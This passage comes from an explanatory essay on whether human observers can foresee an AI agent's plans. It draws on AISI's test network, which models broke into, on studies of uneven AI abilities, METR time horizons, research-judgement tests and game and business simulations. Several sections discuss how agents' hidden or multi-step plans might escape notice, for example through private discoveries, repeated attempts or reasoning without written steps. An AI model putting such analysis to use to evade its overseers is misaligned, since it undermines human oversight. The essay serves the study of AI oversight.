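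According to AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems. They drew on several specialties, including cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier test networks.

The builders had every opportunity to know this network better than a newcomer could, and they knew what an attacker would be after. They still lacked facts about it, including the configuration error. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network to withstand attack for much longer.

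The test does not establish that the models were strongly uncontainable, because nobody showed experts the models' plans beforehand and asked whether they would work. AISI's staff could explain afterwards what the models had done, so they were able to understand the relevant facts. But a model can discover something by experiment and use it within an hour, before anyone has published it. Software experiments also take much less time than laboratory experiments, so waiting for results slows a fast agent less in software than in physics.

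### Consulting specialists or another AI

If an agent's advantage is breadth of knowledge, an observer can ask specialists or use an AI that has read just as much. On this view, breadth gives the agent only a temporary lead.

Asking specialists works well once a plan is visible, as Litt's quick check shows, but it is harder before anyone has seen the plan. Wood believes that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one with about as much work as they put into studying the AI's proof, but nobody had a reason to assemble them then.

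Fifty specialists would find it harder to decide what to talk about than to fit in the meetings. They could hold all 1,225 one-hour conversations in pairs within 49 hours, since 25 pairs can talk at once. Meeting in every possible group of three would take each specialist 1,176 hours, or about 29 working weeks.

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, suggests a way to measure this difficulty. He starts with the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct a proof. If the hints take k bits to write down, and the experts then need time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because without the hints they could try all 2^k possible series. Going from ten bits to thirty raises the number of possible series from 1,024 to more than a billion. Gowers adds that a surprising hint should count for more than its length. The hint "Look for a counterexample" might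 take one bit, but he had thought about the unit distance problem and it had never occurred to him to look for one.

Gowers guesses that the hints for this problem would have been fairly short. If so, the experts were close to the answer without knowing it. Observers who have all the facts behind an agent's plan, but no hint about which ones to combine, could also be close to foreseeing the plan without knowing it.

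An AI with knowledge as broad as that of a panel of people could try many more combinations than the panel could. It could also help judge a plan that spans several specialties. Woodruff and colleagues describe how Gemini, acting as a reviewer, found a fatal flaw that the first human reviewers of a cryptography paper had missed. The paper's definition required perfect consistency, but its construction achieved only a weaker, statistical kind.

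An AI's failure to find something is harder to interpret than a success. Mathematicians have begun to report when models search for a published solution to an Erdős problem and find none. Bubeck and colleagues call this a "soft certificate" that no solution is in print. In April 2026, such a search would have found no solution to the unit distance problem, although many of the ideas needed for one were already in the literature.

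A helper may also fail to report where its knowledge comes from, so an observer could easily mistake a published fact for one that only the helper knows. Two researchers asked GPT-5 about a question in coding theory, and after several faulty attempts it gave them an elegant proof of a lower bound. They worked out the rest and believed the result was new, but then learned that Alon had published it nearly three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound. When someone asked GPT-5 Pro the question afresh, it named Alon's paper.

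If the agent's facts are private, a helper that has read everything public still won't know them. It may be able to rediscover them, and defenders are well placed for this because they can experiment on their own network before an attacker does. A typical run costs $168, which many organisations could afford. But the helper has to be capable enough. A defender with only GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen every attempt fail and might have concluded that the network was safe.

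Even with a good helper, observers need time to catch up, and the agent can keep learning in the meantime. Suppose the agent discovers one useful fact a week and observers find each one four weeks later. Each fact gives the agent only a temporary advantage, but at any moment it knows about four that observers don't. If observers cut the delay to two weeks, the agent would still know about two that they don't.

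## Measuring how uneven AI abilities are

To foresee an agent's plan, an observer must know what the agent can do. With people, the observer can infer much of this from a person's other abilities. Someone who can prove a difficult theorem, for example, can almost certainly count the mugs on a table. Such inferences are unsafe for language models, which surpass people in some abilities and lag in others. An observer can learn little about the rest of a model's abilities from a few impressive results or silly mistakes.

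### From Moravec's paradox to jagged intelligence

Researchers noticed this kind of unevenness long before language models existed. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could surpass people at some tasks while struggling with others that seem basic. According to *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), he found that high-level reasoning took little computation compared with low-level perception. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

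The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a study of office work that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and their co-authors first circulated in 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in how to prompt it.

About half the consultants had to develop a new shoe. They worked through 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their answers about 32% higher. Mollick's early account on One Useful Thing, *centaurs and cyborgs*, put the gain in quality at 40%.

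The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands could grow most. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but notes from interviews with staff contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, and with GPT-4 and training in prompting, 60% did.

Both jobs resembled the consultants' ordinary work, and the researchers had designed them to be about equally complex. The researchers therefore described the limit of AI's abilities as a jagged frontier, with tasks that seem equally hard to people falling on either side. But they had tested the jobs beforehand to make sure one fell inside the frontier and the other outside, so the results don't show how much of a consultant's work lies on each side. They also scored consultants who were using GPT-4, rather than GPT-4 alone, so the lower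 scores on the second job reflect both GPT-4's mistakes and the consultants' willingness to accept them.

In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe AI systems. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, quotes his remark that some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail catastrophically, and "it's not always obvious which is which". Karpathy contrasted this with people, whose abilities tend to rise together from birth to adulthood. Metz gives the example of a software engineer who told several chatbots he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away. He asked whether to walk or drive, and they advised him to walk.

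### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to express a model's unevenness as a single number. They start by comparing the model with people on each task. If the model scores x on task i, and people average μ with a standard deviation of σ, the model's standardised score is

z = (x − μ) / σ.

A z of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations above the human average. The next step is to clip extreme values at a limit C. If C is 3, any score above 3 becomes 3 and any score below −3 becomes −3. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the clipped scores z′ across all N tasks:

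J = √[ (1/N) · Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ],

where z̄′ is their mean. J can range from 0 to C. A model that is equally far above people at everything gets 0, and so does one that is equally far below them. People are better at some things than others too, but a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Gemini models. The first task is AIME 2025, a mathematics contest on which people averaged 6.24 points (standard deviation 3.5). The second is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which people averaged 64.2% (standard deviation 22.8 points).

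| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Standardised | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Puzzle score | 41% | 75% |
| Standardised | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mean of the two | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro was better at both tasks, but it had improved much more at the puzzles, so its index was about 0.6 lower. The example uses only two tasks, so J is half the distance between the two scores. Morris and colleagues offer this comparison as an illustration and leave measuring real models over a full list of tasks to later research.

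The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. In the example, the mathematics scores compare the models with experts, and the puzzle scores compare them with a more general group. If the mathematics scores used the general public instead, both models might well reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would then be 2.01 and 1.26.

The choice of tasks matters as much. Morris and colleagues discuss lists as short as ten to twenty broad cognitive abilities and as long as a European catalogue of about 14,000 job skills. Suppose a model scores 2 in mathematics and −1 in counting objects, which gives an index of 1.5. If a researcher replaces the one mathematics test with ten similar ones, the index drops to 0.86, even though the model is the same and no better at counting.

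Without clipping, one extraordinary ability could outweigh all the others, and a task that no human can do would produce an infinite score. But clipping also hides how far a strong ability exceeds human ability. If human scores follow a normal distribution, about one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations above average, so a good professional mathematician and a system far beyond any mathematician would both score 3 when measured against the public.

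The index can even fall while a model becomes more uneven. If a model scores 8 in mathematics and −1 in counting, and its successor scores 12 and 1, the gap between the two abilities grows from 9 to 11. But after clipping, the scores are 3 and −1 for the first model and 3 and 1 for the second, so the index falls from 2 to 1. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the top 1% or top 0.1% of people, but scores above any such limit would still count as equal. Differences above the limit matter to an observer of a superhuman agent, because the further the agent is above people, the less its plans need resemble theirs.

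A single number also doesn't show which abilities are strong. An AI that is brilliant at persuasion but can't do arithmetic could have the same index as one with the reverse abilities. To foresee an agent's plans, an observer needs the separate scores, which Morris and colleagues call the jaggedness profile.

### Whether models share the same weaknesses

If all models had similar profiles, an observer could learn a good deal about a new one from tests of the others. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this in six systems from Google and OpenAI.

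Prunty and colleagues began with 19,535 questions from existing tests. Two language models rated how much each question demands of various abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the models disagreed and merged the rest into eight groups. They then estimated each system's level c in each group from the questions it got right. If a question demands a level D of some ability, the system's margin is c − D. Its chance of success depends most on its smallest margins, since lacking one ability can make the answer wrong.

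All six systems had very similar profiles. They were strongest in factual knowledge, social understanding and language, and weakest in planning actions, reasoning about how to use things, and keeping track of objects. The average level was 5.59 for factual knowledge and 0.29 for tracking objects. Levels varied much more between abilities than between systems. The systems differed most in planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 and the next best system reached 2.37.

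The six systems' profiles may have a similar shape partly because of how they were measured. Prunty and colleagues point out that a level-4 demand on one ability may not be as hard as a level-4 demand on another. If the raters overstated the demands on factual knowledge, for example, all six systems would appear to know more than they do, which would make their profiles look alike. The three weakest abilities were also the hardest to separate from one another statistically. The scale has no human scores yet, so it can't show where the systems are above or below people. The six systems included small models such as GPT-5-nano and none from the GPT-6 generation.

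In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a vision benchmark, counting remained weak even in models with high overall scores, and counting accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%. Eight models tried each of 2,876 questions three times, and all eight failed 461 of them on every try, including more than half of the counting questions. These results are from before the benchmark included GPT-6 Astra. When models from different companies fail the same questions, the cause is probably something they share rather than one company's mistake.

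No model in *HumanSightBench* was best at everything, and models with similar total scores had different strengths. It is reasonable to guess that an untested model will have a weakness the tested models shared, such as counting, but its other abilities need separate tests.

### Right once and right every time

A model can also be uneven on a single task, answering correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

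The questions come in families of four, with an original and three close variants in each. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and scored them in several ways. On single tries, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. All five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies that top scorer as GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two models that broke into AISI's test network.

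Part of the drop is expected from random errors alone, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Across all 18 models, the gap between the score with several tries and the consistency score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining errors. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text and symbols.

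Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models get wrong, so these figures do not measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models made a mistake on it in four tries, and only if the mistake would look absurd.

The results show that a failure can be a poor guide to what a model can do. An observer who sees an agent fail once may conclude that it can't carry out a plan, when it would succeed on the second or third try. The agent's best performance matters more than its average if it can tell good attempts from bad ones and loses nothing by failing, but its average matters more if a single mistake would ruin the plan.

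### Checkable answers and the choice of data

AI has improved especially fast in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Both therefore suit reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that training on automatically checkable rewards had become a major new stage in building language models. By practicing on mathematics and coding puzzles, the models learned to break problems into intermediate steps. Metz notes that the method works less well for creative writing or philosophy, where a good answer is harder to define.

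The pattern of strengths fits this explanation, but it also fits others. The internet contains a great deal of code and mathematics, and AI companies have commercial reasons to work on programming. A clean test would be to train two copies of a model, one with checkable rewards and one without, and compare their profiles. Morris and colleagues suggest calculating the index at different stages of training and think that checkable rewards may raise it, but they report no measurements.

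Counting objects in pictures doesn't fit this explanation well. Checking whether four mugs in a picture have no steam is as easy as checking a sum, yet models are still bad at such questions. Models improve at a task with checkable answers only if somebody includes it in training and the model can learn from it.

Karpathy has also stressed that companies choose what to include in the training data. "We are slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing," he said in a talk quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. Dubach's main evidence that a model's abilities follow its training data is the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, so this one case can't isolate the effect of the chess data. If Dubach's explanation is right, outside observers will find it harder to foresee a model's strengths, since a company can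 create a new one by adding data that nobody outside has seen.

### Uneven training effort

Both explanations describe training that favours some abilities over others. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, turned this idea into a mathematical theory. Each training step adjusts the model in the direction that most reduces its error. Shu and Wei define the share of effort that goes to ability i as

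Eᵢ = |∇Cᵢ · g| / Σⱼ |∇Cⱼ · g|,

where g is the gradient, which gives the direction of the adjustment, and ∇Cᵢ is the direction that would improve ability i fastest. An ability gets a large share if the two directions are close together.

Suppose the training objective gives full weight to predicting the next word and a weight of 0.01 to long-range consistency. If improving at the first doesn't affect the second, consistency will improve about 1% as fast as it would with full weight. Training one ability also improves another if both require similar changes to the model, and harms it if they require opposite changes.

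Shu and Wei prove, under certain assumptions, that concentrated effort produces uneven gains. Much of this follows from their definitions, because an ability's share of effort at each step is approximately its share of the improvement at that step. Their predictions are more informative. For example, they expect the spread of effort early in training to forecast later unevenness better than model size does. They report no experiments.

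*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) reports experiments on networks small enough to study in detail. Each network saw a series of boards with weights in five slots and had to predict what kind of board would come next. The prediction depended on the total weight in the first slot, on both the current board and earlier ones, and not on the totals in the other four slots.

After training, a simple classifier could read the first slot's total from the networks' internal states 97–98% of the time, but could read the other slots' totals only 5–10% of the time. The networks had learned the part of the addition their task required and little of the rest.

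The networks' predictions were uneven too, with a tiny average error but some large failures. The correct forecast always took one of two forms, depending on the earlier boards. On some specially constructed sequences, a network's error was about as large as the difference between these forms, as if it had not retained information about the earlier boards.

This is the most direct evidence for any of the proposed causes, because Tsiokos knew exactly what the task required and could compare it with what the networks had learned. But some errors remained even when Tsiokos supplied the exact totals, so uneven learning of the sums explains only part of the problem. The networks also had only a few dozen units in their main layers, and Tsiokos leaves open whether large systems behave the same way.

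### Whether the unevenness will last

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that AI may keep getting better while remaining poor at some important things. Her claim is about the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, and she does not think its weaknesses would make it harmless or its progress slow.

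Her first reason is that some tasks will stay hard to check. It may take years to find out whether a business strategy was good. Even planning a child's summer, which involves camps, dates, reviews and friends, has no obvious score to train on.

Toner also points out that some knowledge is hard to give to a model. A programmer can paste a whole code base into a prompt. But one of Toner's colleagues, who manages grants at a university, has to work with several awkward computer systems and partly outdated guidance, and know whom to call for an exception. A model that learned all this might have to learn it again at another university.

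Other people can also be an obstacle. A military user of AI faces an enemy who is trying to make the system fail, while a scientist using AI in a laboratory works in a cooperative setting. Some work is also physical, or depends on physical experience. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds and adjusts his own equipment, and she doubts that an AI without decades of hands-on practice could advise him over a video call as well as an experienced colleague.

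Only some of these are reasons to expect the kind of unevenness that Morris and colleagues measure. A clever person who had never worked at the university would also be lost in its grant system on the first day. This is partly because they would lack information, and a model that could attend meetings and ask questions might learn the system as a new employee does. The problem of checking answers is more fundamental because it affects what a model can learn at all.

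People who expect the gaps to close often argue, as Toner describes it, that once AI can do AI research, it can work on everything it is still bad at. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they grant that a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning and remove its weaknesses. Shu and Wei's theory suggests how this could work, since adding a training objective for a neglected ability gives that ability a larger share of the training effort. With a fixed budget, other abilities would then get less effort, unless they benefited from the same training.

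Recent history partly supports this side. Metz reports that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 had gone by April 2026. The economist Alex Imas told him that "the valleys in the technology are closing". Metz also wrote then that AI systems were not good at generating new ideas. Six months later, specialists were studying the new code in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

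His other main example became outdated just as quickly. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, appeared in March 2026, an average untrained person could solve every puzzle, but the leading AI systems mastered none. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

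People had already found these gaps and could measure them. ARC-AGI-3 gave every company a public score to improve, and an automated researcher could use such a score as easily as a human researcher could. The argument from automated research is weaker where nobody can score the result, because the researcher would have no quick way to tell whether a change had helped. An automated researcher also can't repair a gap it hasn't noticed.

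That obstacle may not be permanent. People become good at strategy without an automatic checker, by learning from a few experiences, from other people's mistakes and from argument. If models come to learn this way, Toner's first reason would be much weaker. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether they will.

The two sides may also be describing different changes. Imas is talking about the weakest abilities improving, while Toner expects some abilities to stay well ahead of others, and both can happen at once. If a model counted as well as a person and proved theorems that no person could, neither ability would be below human level, but its abilities would still be very uneven.

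## Long-horizon planning in language models

Carrying out a plan over weeks requires an agent to keep working toward the same goal throughout, which early language models couldn't do. Nguyen and Fithian estimate in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that GPT-4, released in 2023, completed about half of the software tasks that take a person four minutes. By late 2026, the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about a week. There is much less evidence that they plan well when results come late or rivals respond.

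### From task lengths to a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this ability as a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which a model succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it relies on estimates. A model then attempts each task several times, and a program scores the attempts. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

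p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), as a research note from METR explains.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a horizon of about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). Those two numbers imply a β of about 1.37, which gives the following curve:

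| Time the task takes a person | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96% |
| 20 minutes | 80% |
| 55 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 12% |
| 8 hours | 5% |

A model can therefore complete some tasks longer than its horizon. On this curve, it would complete about one in eight tasks that are more than four times as long as its 50% horizon. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, so the horizon doesn't measure how long a model spends working.

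The curve also averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if task length alone set the chance of success and every attempt were independent.

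This makes it unlikely that models fail long tasks mainly because each extra hour brings another chance to make a mistake. If they did, the results of repeated attempts at one task would differ more often. Many failures seem to happen because the task includes something the model can't do. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a horizon curve can't show how the risk of failure changes during a task, and that researchers need repeated runs to measure this. An observer should therefore be careful about ruling out a plan because of its length. A model may complete a plan several times longer than its horizon if it can do every step, and it may fail every time at a short plan that includes a step it can't do.

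The curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians, tested this in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks. They used item-response theory, a method examiners use to work out from one set of answers how hard each question is and how able each student is. In its basic form, the log-odds that model j completes task i are

α_j − β·θ_i,

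where α_j reflects the model's ability and θ_i is the task's difficulty. They then related difficulty to human time with a line that could bend.

Task difficulty rose with the time humans needed across almost the whole range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A bent line relating difficulty to human time predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did. Predictions improved mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models.

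Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason to assume that this trend will hold for longer tasks. The step from a one-week horizon to a ten-week one could therefore be easy or very hard.

### The November 2026 update

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were barely long enough to measure the best models. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but none was longer than 30 hours. In May, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

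METR published new measurements on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), using a new suite with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That rate multiplies the horizon by about ten every year, so if the trend continues, the best models will have a horizon of about ten working weeks by November 2027.

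The growth rate is more certain than the estimate of a week-long time horizon. Faisal notes that most human times in the new suite are estimates. In its note on the earlier suite, METR found that about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true time, so a task listed at 40 hours could easily take 10. The longest listed times are also the most likely to be overestimates.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how errors in the human completion times affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could mean a true horizon of 17 or 92 hours. But the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged.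 The doubling time could still change if stronger engineers did the harder tasks, because the recorded times would then be too short by a factor that grew with difficulty. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

The models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. In one, they had to design a test of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff considered none of the designs useful. However, METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. There are only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them.

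### Software tasks and strategic plans

METR's software tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success. Its typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system. An engineer can do that for a week without thinking more than an hour ahead, because each fix reveals the next problem. By contrast, someone opening a restaurant has to sign a ten-year lease before the first customer arrives, and a competitor across the road may cut prices in response.

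A week-long horizon shows that a model can keep going, recover from errors and remember what it has tried. Strategic planning needs all of these abilities, but it also requires choosing a direction before there is any sign of whether it will work, and allowing for how other people will respond.

A model's horizon in one kind of work is also a poor predictor of its horizon in another. METR found that horizons grew exponentially in other fields too, but from very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The jaggedness index measures this same unevenness. In some fields, a horizon may have little meaning. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies of video understanding and of a broad range of jobs in which the time people need for a task only weakly predicted whether an AI could do it.

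The AI companies' own research tests their systems on less tidy tasks. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People directed the work, set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) examined where the agents remained uneven. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (2026), the agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs trained models.

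In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from models' time horizons on real tasks that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what models can do. According to Faisal's summary of the analysis, the horizon at an 80% success rate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam estimates that the same models' horizons on METR's scale are about nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

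Those longer estimates are extrapolations from a general index of benchmark scores, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. The choice of an 80% success rate matters too. If agents complete nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours, OpenAI's 50% horizon is probably two or three hours, around ten times its 80% horizon. Success falls so slowly as tasks get longer that something other than length must be causing many failures on short tasks.

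Impossible tasks could be one cause, an objection Naam addresses. If 15% of the tasks that employees assign were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that an agent with a week-long horizon on METR's tasks can't necessarily do a week of dependable office work.

### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

Two tests of research judgement from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. They compared it on each task with the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts, and found that it used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently. By this measure, models' efficiency has doubled about every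 three months since December 2025.

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between the two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

With only 92 pairs, guessing would produce a score between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20. The August score is therefore at the edge of what luck could explain, and a score a little below half needn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra has its preferences backwards. But luck can't easily explain the gap between the models and the estimate for people.

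Both results can hold because the models in *TasteVal* got feedback. After each experiment, Opus 5.5 could drop an idea that wasn't working, whereas the models in *TASTE* had to judge a proposal before anyone had tried it. A model can be good at improving its work through feedback and still be bad at judging untried proposals.

The two tests also define a right answer differently. *TasteVal* uses experimental results, while *TASTE* uses the judgement of experts, who may be wrong. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks on *TASTE* when it correctly disagreed with them. That seems unlikely to explain scores near chance, since such a model should still agree with the experts on the easier pairs.

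An agent is therefore likely to plan best where it can easily try things and see what happens, as it can in most software. An agent planning to enter a new market or win over a parliament would have few such chances, and would need the kind of judgement that *TASTE* measures.

### Unfamiliar and changing worlds

The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles test whether a model can plan without being told the rules. The model has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the test appeared in March 2026, the leading models could do almost none of this. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% with the standard test setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review.

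The software around a model also affects how well it appears to plan. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 30 points higher with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models than with the standard one. An observer who tests an agent with one setup may underestimate what it can do with another.

The puzzles are short, and each gives the player feedback throughout. The strategy game Civilization VI is closer to real strategy because it runs for hundreds of turns and has six ways to win. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), by someone who builds AI for governments, describes connecting language models to the game through 76 software tools.

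In one game, the agent had built a dominant trade network and alliances on every border, and was close to a diplomatic victory. But over about a hundred turns, French culture had spread into every city on the map. By the time the agent recognised the threat, it had no peaceful way to stop the spread, and the countermeasures it tried failed. On turn 305, it destroyed the French city of Toulouse with nuclear weapons. France still won, by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block.

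The agent was the observer who failed to foresee a rival's plan. It had plenty of time, and it could follow what France was doing once it looked. But a human player sees the map, the warnings and the moving armies at once, while the agent saw only what it asked for. If it didn't request a list of its own units, it wouldn't learn that an enemy soldier was two tiles from its city. The essay calls this the "sensorium effect". In another game, with the agent leading India, France spread its religion for 76 turns even though the agent had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them.

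It is hard to tell how much of this was bad planning and how much came from seeing only the facts the agent requested by name. A person playing under the same restriction might overlook France too, but the essay's account of these games doesn't include that comparison. A useful test would send the agent a short summary of every rival's progress every ten turns. The problem was attention if the agent then stops France in time, and strategy if it reads the summaries but keeps building trade routes.

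Business simulations test whether a model can keep a simple operation going. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each day's work is easy. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong. In some, the model misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, then spiralled into irrelevant activity and rarely recovered. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's context window filling up, so lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

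Those models are several generations old and had horizons of under an hour, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. How they failed is more informative. One misunderstanding about a delivery could ruin months of simulated trading, because the model built later decisions on it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* similarly reports that earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that didn't reason before acting, even when the experimenters supplied the plan and the necessary knowledge. When it reasoned first, Qwen3 was still fairly accurate at the hundredth turn.

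### What a short horizon rules out

If an agent can't sustain a long plan, an observer has fewer plans to worry about. Suppose a hidden plan has ten stages, and the agent has an 80% chance of completing each one and can't repair a failure. It will complete the whole plan about 11% of the time. Dividing the stages among ten agents may not help, since teams tend to do worse than single agents when each step depends on the one before.

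A one-stage plan still works 80% of the time. An agent that knows of a flaw in a lock can open the door in one step, and an observer who doesn't know about the flaw won't foresee it. Bad planning limits how far ahead an agent can surprise an observer, but it doesn't make the first step easier to guess.

A series of short plans can also lead to a distant outcome. A person who takes whichever job pays best each year may end up running a shipping company in Singapore without intending to, and an observer would have found no twenty-year plan to predict it from. An agent that repeatedly takes the best available step could likewise reach a position that nobody foresaw, including the agent. After each step, an observer has a chance to notice where the agent is heading, but only if someone is checking.

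Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. If a plan with an 11% chance of success gets 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 90%. An observer who notices the first few failures could stop further attempts, but may miss the warning if the failures look like ordinary bugs or happen in different companies that don't share information.

Limits on agents' planning ability also go out of date. At the rate of progress METR measured, a safety case that relies on agents being unable to manage ten weeks of software work would hold for about a year before they had an even chance of doing so. A case that relies on poor strategic judgement might last longer, but nobody has measured strategic judgement well enough to say how long.

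### Reasoning without written steps

Long plans give observers another advantage because a language model usually has to write in order to think for long. Before answering a hard question, it writes out its reasoning, which researchers call chain of thought. Otherwise, the network has to do all the work internally while producing its answer, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence. A person or another AI can read the reasoning and may find the plan there before the agent acts.

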